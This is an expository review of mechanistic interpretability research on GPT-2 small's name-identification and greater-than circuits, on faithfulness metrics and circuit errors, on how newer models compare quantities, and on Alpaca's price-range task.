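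Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured what each later head $c$ contributes to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

with the sum running over all components after the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%.

The backup name movers are therefore still needed to explain the rest of the self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues found that they work by a different mechanism from copy suppression. Copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so the negative heads' share of self-repair doesn't depend on dropout. Wang and colleagues' guess that the backups come from dropout could still be right.

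### Position and name as formal variables

Wang and colleagues summarised the S-inhibition heads' position and name signals as a simple sum but didn't try to locate each signal separately in the heads' outputs. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) turned the sum into a causal model and tried to locate its variables.

The causal model computes two intermediate variables from the text, $S_{\text{Pos}}$ for the position of the repeated name and $S_{\text{Tok}}$ for the name itself. It predicts the logit difference by adding two fixed weights, one for each variable, and reverses the sign of a weight when its variable doesn't match the text being answered.

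Suppose the base is the usual sentence, in which John gives Mary a drink, and the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The source repeats a different name, in a different position. Wang and colleagues' weights are 2.31 for $S_{\text{Pos}}$ and 0.99 for $S_{\text{Tok}}$, though the benchmark fits its own. With their weights, swapping in only $S_{\text{Pos}}$ from the source should change the logit difference to −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. Swapping in only $S_{\text{Tok}}$ should give +1.32, and swapping in both should give −3.30. An experiment that replaces the heads' entire output can test only the last prediction.

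Mueller and colleagues scored alignments by mean squared error rather than IIA because the model predicts a number. The best alignment using whole heads matched position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with an error of 2.45, and the name to head 8.10, with an error of 2.82. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions within the heads' outputs, reduced the errors to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name.

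The two signals can therefore be partly separated, and the finding that one head carries more of the name than the others is new. But the fit is rough, since an error of 2.20 means a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, and the full logit difference in Wang and colleagues' data was only 3.56. The benchmark also excludes every prompt that the network gets wrong, so these scores don't cover its mistakes.

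### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out that they tested it by ablating whole heads, which is more lenient than ablating individual connections. For example, the circuit excludes the direct connection from the duplicate token heads to the name movers, because that information is supposed to pass through the S-inhibition heads. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves this direct connection working, since the heads at both ends are in the circuit.

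The replacement values matter too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads with several kinds of ablation, using

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}.$$

Here $m_M$, $m_C$ and $m_\varnothing$ are the average logit differences of the full network, the circuit, and an empty circuit with everything ablated. The score was 0.956 when averages over three-person sentences replaced the other heads' outputs, and 0.644 when the replacements came from a single three-person sentence. It was 0.906 when the replacements were constants learned to keep the circuit's output close to GPT-2's. Because the score subtracts $m_\varnothing$, none of these values is directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%.

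The score is probably low because a single sentence brings in its own names, place and object, while an average blurs them. Either way, the heads in the circuit receive inputs that they wouldn't get in the intact network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this can make a worse circuit look better in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They made alternative circuits of the same size by replacing some of the published circuit's connections, then checked which circuit more often chose the same name as GPT-2 on new prompts. The worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 4.4% of comparisons under resample ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

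That comparison somewhat favours resampling, because the check on new prompts also used it. But the team has more direct evidence that the altered inputs cause the wrong rankings. They selected 100 wrong rankings from 14 tasks and restored some of the signals that ablation had replaced, leaving both circuits unchanged. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases.

A faithfulness score can also be too high. Under mean ablation, one automated search method found a circuit that scored 1.486, which means it gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than GPT-2 does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards good performance and one that penalises any difference from the full network, including an improvement. Wang and colleagues' naive 13-head circuit had already shown the need for this.

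### Is GPT-2 right 99% or 80% of the time?

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on this task range from about 80% to over 99%, mainly because researchers count different things as mistakes. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is the share of sentences in which the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues scored their prompts the same way and found 884 errors in 100,000, an accuracy of 99.1%.

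Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, reported that GPT-2 succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. They let GPT-2 continue each prompt with its most probable tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. Writing "the" or "his" counts as a failure even if "Mary" still ranks far above "John". This test is much harder than comparing the two names, because the right name's probability averaged only 49% in Wang and colleagues' data.

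The choice of prompts lowered the figure further. In 45 of the 300 prompts, the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of these. A plausible explanation is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", which would not count as an error in a comparison of two names. GPT-2 failed on 19 of the other 255 prompts, an accuracy of 92.5%, close to the 92% that Mueller and colleagues measured on their own prompts, also by letting the network generate the answer.

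Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for an internal cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". If it caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four repeats with newly generated prompts, "the keys" still caused most prompts to fail, but other features were most strongly associated with failure.

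### The circuit misses most of GPT-2's mistakes

GPT-2 makes errors on fewer than 1% of prompts by the two-name measure, so a circuit can differ from GPT-2 on nearly all of those prompts without much effect on its average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the errors separately. They took all 884, along with 10,000 prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly, and checked how often a circuit chooses the same name as GPT-2. They tested the 26 heads and circuits from three automated search methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

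| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where GPT-2 is right | Agreement where GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
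| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

A circuit that always picked the right one of the two names would score 100% in the fourth column and 0% in the fifth. Under mean ablation, the 26 heads come close to those scores and do the task better than GPT-2 does, which is a fault in a circuit meant to explain GPT-2.

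Under resample ablation, the circuit matches 40.6% of GPT-2's errors but also reverses nearly 9% of its right answers. Some of the extra agreement on errors may just come from a noisier circuit.

The 26 heads keep GPT-2's correct answers far more often than its errors, and narrow margins can't explain most of that gap. To test whether the errors were near-ties that any small disturbance would flip, the team matched 805 of them with correct answers that GPT-2 had chosen by an equally narrow margin. Under mean ablation, the heads kept 94.9% of these correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

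All three automated methods try to match GPT-2's output probabilities, including on prompts it gets wrong, so they did not miss the errors simply because they had been trained to find right answers. When the team gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding the right heads worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of head and token position outside the original circuit for ones that would reproduce the errors. They added 63, which more than tripled the circuit's size. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

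Adding almost anything to the circuit would produce some of that gain. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. The original circuit reproduced 20.4% when its scores were shifted towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the larger circuit. The chosen heads reproduced far more errors than either. They also raised agreement on both errors and correct prompts under resample ablation, although the search had used only mean ablation.

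### How GPT-2 picks Courtney instead of Sara

One prompt that GPT-2 gets wrong is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right name is Sara, but GPT-2 prefers Courtney. The original circuit chooses Sara in the usual way, by steering the name movers away from the repeated name.

The added heads bring in information from the object, "bone". This changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on from the second "Courtney", and therefore the queries that the name movers compute. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. The heads in the original circuit still work as usual, but they produce the wrong answer because their input has changed. Wang and colleagues' ablation hid this influence because averaging over many sentences removes most information about the particular object.

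Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on all 137 recovered errors. They inserted the changed part of the larger circuit's S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, keeping the keys and values fixed. The original circuit then produced the wrong name in 120 of the 137 prompts.

They then changed only what the added heads read from the object, taking it from a version of each prompt with "snack" as the object. This restored the right name in 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So in most of the corrected prompts, the object has its effect through the S-inhibition heads, though the experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

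Some errors also involve the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had largely set aside. In the larger circuit, five heads in the first layer change how the network represents the right name at its own position, so the name movers attend to that name less and the negative name movers attend to it more. Inserting only the changed keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys elsewhere reproduced none.

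The three-step algorithm does not take into account the object or differences between names. It remains a good description of how GPT-2 usually gets the right answer, but these experiments show that it does not fully explain how GPT-2 selects a name.

### Do circuits carry over to other prompts?

All of these tests use prompts much like the original ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, rewrote the task in several forms, searched for a separate circuit for each, and tested each circuit on the other forms. The search was automatic and kept 5% of the network's connections in each circuit, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 26 heads.

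In one form, letters replace names, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". Another adds a clause that mentions Mary again, and a third uses the passive ("John was given a drink by"). In the three-person form, John and Mary give a drink to Sam. The table compares the circuit found on ordinary two-name prompts with the one found on each form. The first pair of columns shows results from EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. The second pair shows results from patching every connection directly, which is slower and more exact, though the team could run it on only 200 prompts instead of 600.

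| Form tested | Own circuit, EAP-IG | Two-name circuit, EAP-IG | Own circuit, direct patching | Two-name circuit, direct patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mary mentioned again | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Passive | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Letters | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

A circuit's faithfulness on another prompt form can only be interpreted by comparing it with the score of that form's own circuit. With EAP-IG, the passive form's own circuit reaches only 0.52, so a transferred circuit's score of 0.55 on passive prompts does not show a failure to transfer. The search method had found a poor circuit for the passive form.

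The two-name circuit fails most clearly when letters replace the names. With both search methods, it does much worse on letters than the letters' own circuit, and the letter circuit also does worse than the two-name circuit on names (0.60 against 0.73 with EAP-IG, and 0.65 against 0.94 with direct patching). Difficulty can't explain this, since GPT-2 gets about 99% of prompts right in both forms. Of all the connections in either EAP-IG circuit, 30% are in both, compared with typically 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same dataset. Rai and colleagues found the same two-way failure between names and letters in two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

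The circuit found also depends on the order of the names. With direct patching, a circuit found using only sentences that introduce Mary first scores 0.54 on sentences that introduce John first, compared with 0.94 for the circuit found on John-first sentences. The John-first circuit scores 0.93 on Mary-first sentences, slightly above the Mary-first circuit's 0.87. The John-first circuit may therefore contain everything needed for both orders, while the Mary-first circuit lacks part of it.

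Wang and colleagues' data mixed both orders, and a good score on mixed data doesn't prove there is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two-name prompts with an unrelated task, continuing a repeated list of names. When they used EAP-IG to find the circuits, the one for the list task scored −0.47 on the two-name task, worse than no circuit. But a single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each, and nearly all of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

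## How does GPT-2 small pick an end year later than the start year?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the two-name task contains only attention heads. Picking a later year also depends on MLPs, and Hanna and colleagues traced the computation inside one MLP to individual neurons. Their prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "siege", "voyage" or "marriage". The last two digits of the start year (32 in this case) range from 02 to 98.

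The excluded single-token years include 20th-century years and round years like 1700. Because 1700 is a single token, the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text, so GPT-2 isn't trained to predict "00" after "17", even where 1700 would be a sensible answer. The first and last remaining start years of each century are also excluded, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending.

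### Two ways to score the answer

The two-name task has one right answer, but here any later year will do. Hanna and colleagues therefore scored the whole distribution over two-digit endings. If $p_y$ is the probability of ending $y$ and $YY$ is the start year's ending, the probability difference is

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y .$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. If all the probability went to two-digit endings, that average would mean about 91% went to valid years and 9% to invalid ones. The most probable ending was valid for every prompt.

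A network that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without looking at the start year. The second metric, cutoff sharpness, catches this by comparing the years on either side of the start:

$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1} .$$

GPT-2 scored only 6.0% because the probability is spread over many valid years, so no single year can have much of it. The probability is highest for roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year and then falls, probably because wars and voyages in GPT-2's training text seldom last longer. So its answers reflect typical durations as well as the comparison with the start year.

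### How the start year reaches the last position

To find the circuit, the team used path patching with a second set of prompts, the 01-dataset, which is identical except that every start year ends in 01. A component that normally favours endings above 32 will favour endings above 01 when given the altered prompt, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

The team first patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the logits. Head 9.1 and the last four MLPs (8, 9, 10 and 11) had the largest effects. MLPs can't read earlier positions, so the team worked backwards to find how the "32" reaches them. MLP 11 relies mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 gets its information from heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

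These heads attend from the final position to the start year's last two digits. To see each head's effect on the prediction, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, a technique called the logit lens. The heads raised the logit of those two digits more than that of any other token in the vocabulary.

The form of the prompt probably explains this. The final "17" repeats an earlier "17" that was followed by "32", so an induction head would attend to "32" and raise its logit. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the two main induction heads in the two-name circuit, and *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) also lists 5.1 and 7.10 as induction heads. "32" is not a valid answer, since the end year must be later, but it gives the MLPs the number they need.

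The team also traced the circuit back to the input tokens. At the position of the "32", the first four MLPs and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 build the representation that the later heads carry forward.

### What each MLP contributes

The team patched each MLP's direct path to the logits separately from its indirect paths through later MLPs. The percentages in the table are the resulting drops in performance, and the last column describes the logit lens results.

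| MLP | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Effect on the year logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | follows the start year, with no general rise for later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | raises years after the start |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | raises years after the start |
| 11 | direct only | none possible | raises roughly the first 50 years after the start |

MLP 8 mainly prepares the input for the other MLPs, and MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of the three with reported figures. GPT-2 therefore compares the years in steps across several layers. MLP 11's narrower range suggests that the layers that rule out earlier years also limit how long an event can last.

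### Testing the whole circuit

For the main test, Hanna and colleagues fed the real prompt only through the paths in the circuit and the 01 version through everything else. This test is strict because even the MLPs in the circuit receive some 01 information from components outside it. The paper reports a probability difference of 72.7%, or 89.5% of the full network's score (89.0% when calculated from the rounded figures). Cutoff sharpness rose to 8%, so by that measure the circuit separates valid from invalid years better than GPT-2 does.

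The longer circuit that starts from the input tokens scored 71.5% in a test where the heads still computed their queries from the real prompt. Where the heads attend matters somewhat. Patching both their queries and keys lowered the score by 15%, because they attend only weakly to a start year of 01.

The team then reversed the main test, feeding the 01 prompt through the circuit and the real prompt through the rest. The score fell to −36.6%, meaning invalid years received more probability than valid ones. Losing track of the start year would not necessarily push the score below zero. GPT-2 was probably completing the prompt as if the war had begun in 1701. It favoured years soon after 1701, most of which are too early for the real prompt.

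Both results are good evidence that the start year affects the answer mainly through these paths, but they don't test what the MLPs do with that year.

### How ten neurons add up to a comparison

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. The team patched the direct path from each neuron to the logits, and most of these patches made almost no difference. For the few neurons that did matter, the team worked out which years' logits each one raises or lowers.

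A neuron's activation can change with the start year, but the direction it writes in is fixed by its output weights. Ignoring a final normalisation step, neuron $i$ contributes

$$c_i(YY, y) = a_i(YY)\, w_i(y)$$

to the logit of year $y$. Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation for that start year, and $w_i$ is its fixed pattern of raised and lowered years. A different start year can make the pattern stronger, weaker or reversed, but can't move the point where it changes from low to high. A comparison needs that point to move, from between 32 and 33 for one prompt to between 70 and 71 for another. So no single neuron can do it.

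Several neurons added together can compute greater-than, because different start years activate them in different proportions. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of late years whatever the start year. The third does almost nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but has a clear effect for the others. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in the last decade or so of the century, where few valid answers remain. Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons and got a rough version of greater-than. The top 100 or 200 gave a much cleaner version, with a visible step between each start year and the year after it.

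The logit lens leaves out the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before computing the logits, and this omission could have distorted these patterns. So the team repeated the analysis by patching the ten neurons and measuring the change in the actual logits. The patterns were essentially the same except in size.

### The years are in order, but does GPT-2 use the order?

The neuron results show how the model assembles the right output, but not which property of the start year the MLPs respond to. GPT-2 may represent years in numerical order, which would let the MLPs use a year's place in the sequence.

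The activations are ordered by year. The team took one prompt for each of the 97 start years and plotted the input to MLP 8 along the two directions in which it varied most. The points curved clockwise from the earliest years to the latest. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same arrangement, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside it, did not. GPT-2's initial vectors for the number tokens already have this ordering, so it doesn't originate in these heads. The exceptions are the vectors for 02 to 09, which form a separate cluster.

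But when the team removed the directions that contain this ordering, performance hardly changed. They also used a method called LEACE to erase everything a linear classifier could recover about the start year from the heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues call this only slightly lower, which somewhat understates the loss of a fifth of the score, but most of the ability survived. The MLPs may use the year in a non-linear form, or receive it by routes that this experiment did not alter.

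This is the clearest gap in the explanation. Without the ablations, it would have been easy to conclude from a plot of the ordered years that GPT-2 uses this ordering to compare them.

### Other prompts that use the circuit

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should also work in other sentences. The team tried three other prompts in which a larger number makes sense and measured how much of GPT-2's performance remained when they ablated every connection outside the original circuit.

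| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | 98.8% |
| The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | 67.8% |

The price prompt shows that the circuit isn't restricted to dates. On the list prompt, GPT-2 small also uses MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding these to the circuit raised the figure for that prompt to 90.3%.

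GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be earlier than 32, but GPT-2 predicts later years. It makes the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", where the numbers should count down. In both cases the original circuit recovers over 90% of the behaviour, and disabling parts of it improves the answers.

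Random lists of years produce a milder version of this. GPT-2 mostly continues a short list with a year later than the last one, although nothing in the list calls for that. The tendency fades as the list gets longer, and when the list has 20 years, about half of the probability is on earlier ones. The team found that the model uses the greater-than circuit here too. The circuit seems to respond more to a repeated century than to the meaning of "from" and "to", which fits the role that induction heads probably play.

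Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses a different set of heads and MLPs, instead of this circuit, for some prompts that call for a comparison. For example, after "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats "32". When a list of years is in descending order, it spreads its predictions about evenly above and below the last year.

### Lookup table or general comparison?

These results fit two explanations. GPT-2 might have a general method for comparing numbers and apply it to years, or its MLPs might store a table that lists the later endings for each start year. The table would need only about a hundred rows, so GPT-2 could plausibly have learned it from dates in its training text.

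The ordered representation and the transfer to prices are evidence that GPT-2 uses a general method to compare numbers. But the order hasn't been shown to affect the output much, and a lookup table could also work for prices if the same heads carried the number to the same MLPs. GPT-2's failures are harder to reconcile with a general method. A system that could compare two numbers should be able to pick either a larger or a smaller one, but GPT-2 picks larger numbers when it should pick smaller ones. It also can't complete "1732 is smaller than 17".

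Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between the two, because even if the MLPs only retrieve stored answers, the heads have to detect a suitable context and select the right number. That seems fair, though the evidence leans towards retrieval. The patching experiments can't distinguish a table from a comparison, because both would give the same outputs for every pair of years in the data.

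### Do other methods find the same circuit?

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) soon automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back through the network one connection at a time. It replaces what each connection carries with its value on the 01 prompt. If this changes the output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently. On the year task, it kept 68 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were already in the hand-found circuit, and they included all five types of component identified in the original study.

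This confirms that the original search didn't depend on the team's choices about where to look next. It is weaker as independent evidence because ACDC uses the same kind of patching and the same 01 prompts. Conmy and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the replacement prompts and that ACDC fails at some settings. Later work made the search faster. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores several methods by how well they recover hand-found circuits, including the one for this task. This scoring treats the original circuit as correct, so it can't reveal an error in it. The task remains a standard benchmark, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses the 01 prompts.

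Agreement between searches also doesn't prove that the circuit is the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task in five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but the paper found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different. In the models above the smallest size, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The paper didn't study the year task, but its result is a reason not to attach much importance to exactly which 68 connections ACDC kept.

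*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) challenges the circuit more directly, by applying statistical tests to six published circuits. For both the year task and the two-name task, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. The damage should be equal if the rest of the network has no influence on the answer, so components outside the circuit must affect it, at least when the circuit is broken.

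Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the circuit in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 puts a probability of 0.750 on valid years, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2, even though it has no layers 8 to 11. Its accuracy on the two-name task is 35.2%, which is worse than chance. Head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 attends to the start year much as head 9.1 does in GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns.

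They describe this as the larger model's comparison head moving to an earlier layer, but in Hanna and colleagues' account, head 9.1 only carries the year and the MLPs do the comparing. Head 4.1 may also have started as a copy of 9.1, since DistilGPT-2 was initialized from every other layer of GPT-2 and the two heads have the same number within their layers.

### A second look inside MLP 10

Adding up hundreds of neurons gives the right output, but the sum is hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Given the MLP's input $x$, it computes

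$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what makes the feature active, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on total activation:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

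The team ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the features whose activations varied most. These features get their input largely through head 9.1, which agrees with the original circuit. The team also checked this connection using only the model's weights. They ranked tokens by how strongly each would activate the features through head 9.1, and two-digit numbers came out near the top. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

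Each of the three features that varied most responds to start years in a certain range, raises later years and lowers earlier ones. As a hypothetical example, one feature might respond to starts in the 30s and raise everything from 40 on, while another responds to starts in the 60s and raises everything from 70 on. A start year between the two ranges could activate both weakly, and overlapping features like these would give an approximate cutoff for every start year. If MLP 10 works this way, it has learned a few coarse rules that together look like a comparison, rather than storing a separate row for each year or subtracting one number from another.

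To compare the transcoder's features with the MLP's neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ features or neurons that varied most, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. A handful of features recovered most of GPT-2's performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. Performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raises all years about equally, and they also reported the results without it. The full transcoder never quite matched the original MLP.

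The comparison may be somewhat biased against the neurons. The team ranked them by how much they vary, whereas Hanna and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the answer, and a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer. The team also removed the 24th feature after seeing that it did harm, which favours the transcoder.

A more basic concern is whether a transcoder's features reflect the network itself or result from how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the later layers, features that closely match a single neuron typically account for about half or more of all feature activity. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times closely matched a single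 neuron. Many of the features without such a match changed between runs.

They didn't test GPT-2, whose MLPs have a simpler design, but someone could apply the same check to the year features by retraining the MLP 10 transcoder and seeing whether the same ranges appear. Until then, the range account is a plausible simplification of what the neurons do, but it has less causal evidence than the circuit itself.

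### How newer models compare quantities

Current models compare numbers far more reliably than GPT-2 small does. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a harder question: "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The shorter length has the larger number, so the model has to consider the units.

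For quantities with numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and unit sizes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the correct answer depends on the sign of

$$\underbrace{\log r_1 - \log r_2}_{N} + \underbrace{\log s_1 - \log s_2}_{U} .$$

In the example, the number difference $N$ is about 1.96 in base-10 logarithms and the unit difference $U$ is −2. Their sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models answered well when the sum was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero. Exact conversion to a common unit would not by itself predict the particular mistakes they made.

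The team fitted linear regressions to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base prefers one answer to the other. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in preference that each regression explains, for metric lengths on held-out questions. The last column covers questions where the two lengths are close, with the longer at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Information given to the regression | All questions | Close calls |
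|---|---|---|
| Exact difference, $N + U$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact values of $N$ and $U$ | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of $N$ and $U$ | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether $N$ and $U$ pass various thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |

When the two lengths are close, knowing which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit predicts the model's preference much better than knowing the actual difference. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rough cues about numbers and units, and go wrong when the cues conflict. The same pattern appeared in the other models and with other units, including pounds and miles.

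Regressions only show correlations with the model's answers, so the team also ran interchange interventions. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one set of directions in the residual stream for $N$ and another for $U$. They then took $N$ from one source input and $U$ from a second, and inserted both while running the model on the base input.

Suppose the base question is about 7 km and 2 cm, and the model correctly answers "7 km". The first source question is about 110 cm and 1.2 m, with $N = 1.96$. The second is about 3 m and 5 km, with $U = -3$. The sum is −1.04, so after the swap the model should answer with the second quantity in the base question, "2 cm".

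The team chose the swaps so that half would change the answer, which makes an IIA of 0.5 chance. At the last token of the second unit, IIA for Qwen3-4B-Base ranged from 0.876 to 0.955 across four layers and three training runs. The team also tried three other sets of variables: the two lengths on a common scale, the two numbers and two units as four separate values, and $N$ together with the two separate units. All three scored above chance but below $N$ and $U$ at every layer the team reported for this model.

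This is good evidence that the model keeps a number difference and a unit difference that can be changed separately. But it doesn't show that the model uses rough cues, because the causal model in this test adds the exact values of $N$ and $U$, which is a correct way to compare the lengths. The evidence for heuristics comes from the regressions and the pattern of errors. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism, and they didn't trace which heads or MLPs compute the two differences.

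Their task also differs from the year task in that the model is given both quantities and has to choose one, so the results don't directly revise Hanna and colleagues' circuit. But they make it less likely that GPT-2 uses a patchwork of partial rules just because it is small. Newer models can avoid the problem by writing out the conversion. When the team asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm before answering correctly.

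## How does Alpaca decide whether a price lies in a range?

Wu and colleagues searched Alpaca's activations for the variables in four causal models of the price task. The two models that check the amount against a bound matched Alpaca's behaviour well, and the two that treat the range as a whole matched it poorly.

The prompt gives two bounds and then an amount, and Alpaca should answer "yes" only if the amount lies between them. The team drew the numbers at random from 0.00 to 9.99 and kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ranges. Within those limits, it answered 85% of the questions correctly.

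The task is this simple because open models in 2023 could do few others that suited the method. The team wanted a question with an intermediate step, and asking whether something costs more than 2.50 dollars doesn't have one. They tried maths, logic and coding problems on several instruction-tuned models, but the models mostly did too badly to show any reliable behaviour to explain.

### Four causal models with the same answers

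The amount is $x$, the lower bound is $l$ and the upper bound is $u$. Each causal model has its own intermediate variables, but all four always give the right answer.

| Causal model | Variables the team searched for | Answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether $x$ is above $l$ | this is true and $x$ is below $u$ |
| Left and right boundary | whether $x$ is above $l$; whether $x$ is below $u$ | both are true |
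| Mid-point distance | the mid-point $m = (l+u)/2$ | $\lvert x - m \rvert \le (u-l)/2$ |
| Bracket identity | the pair $(l, u)$ | $x$ lies between the two |

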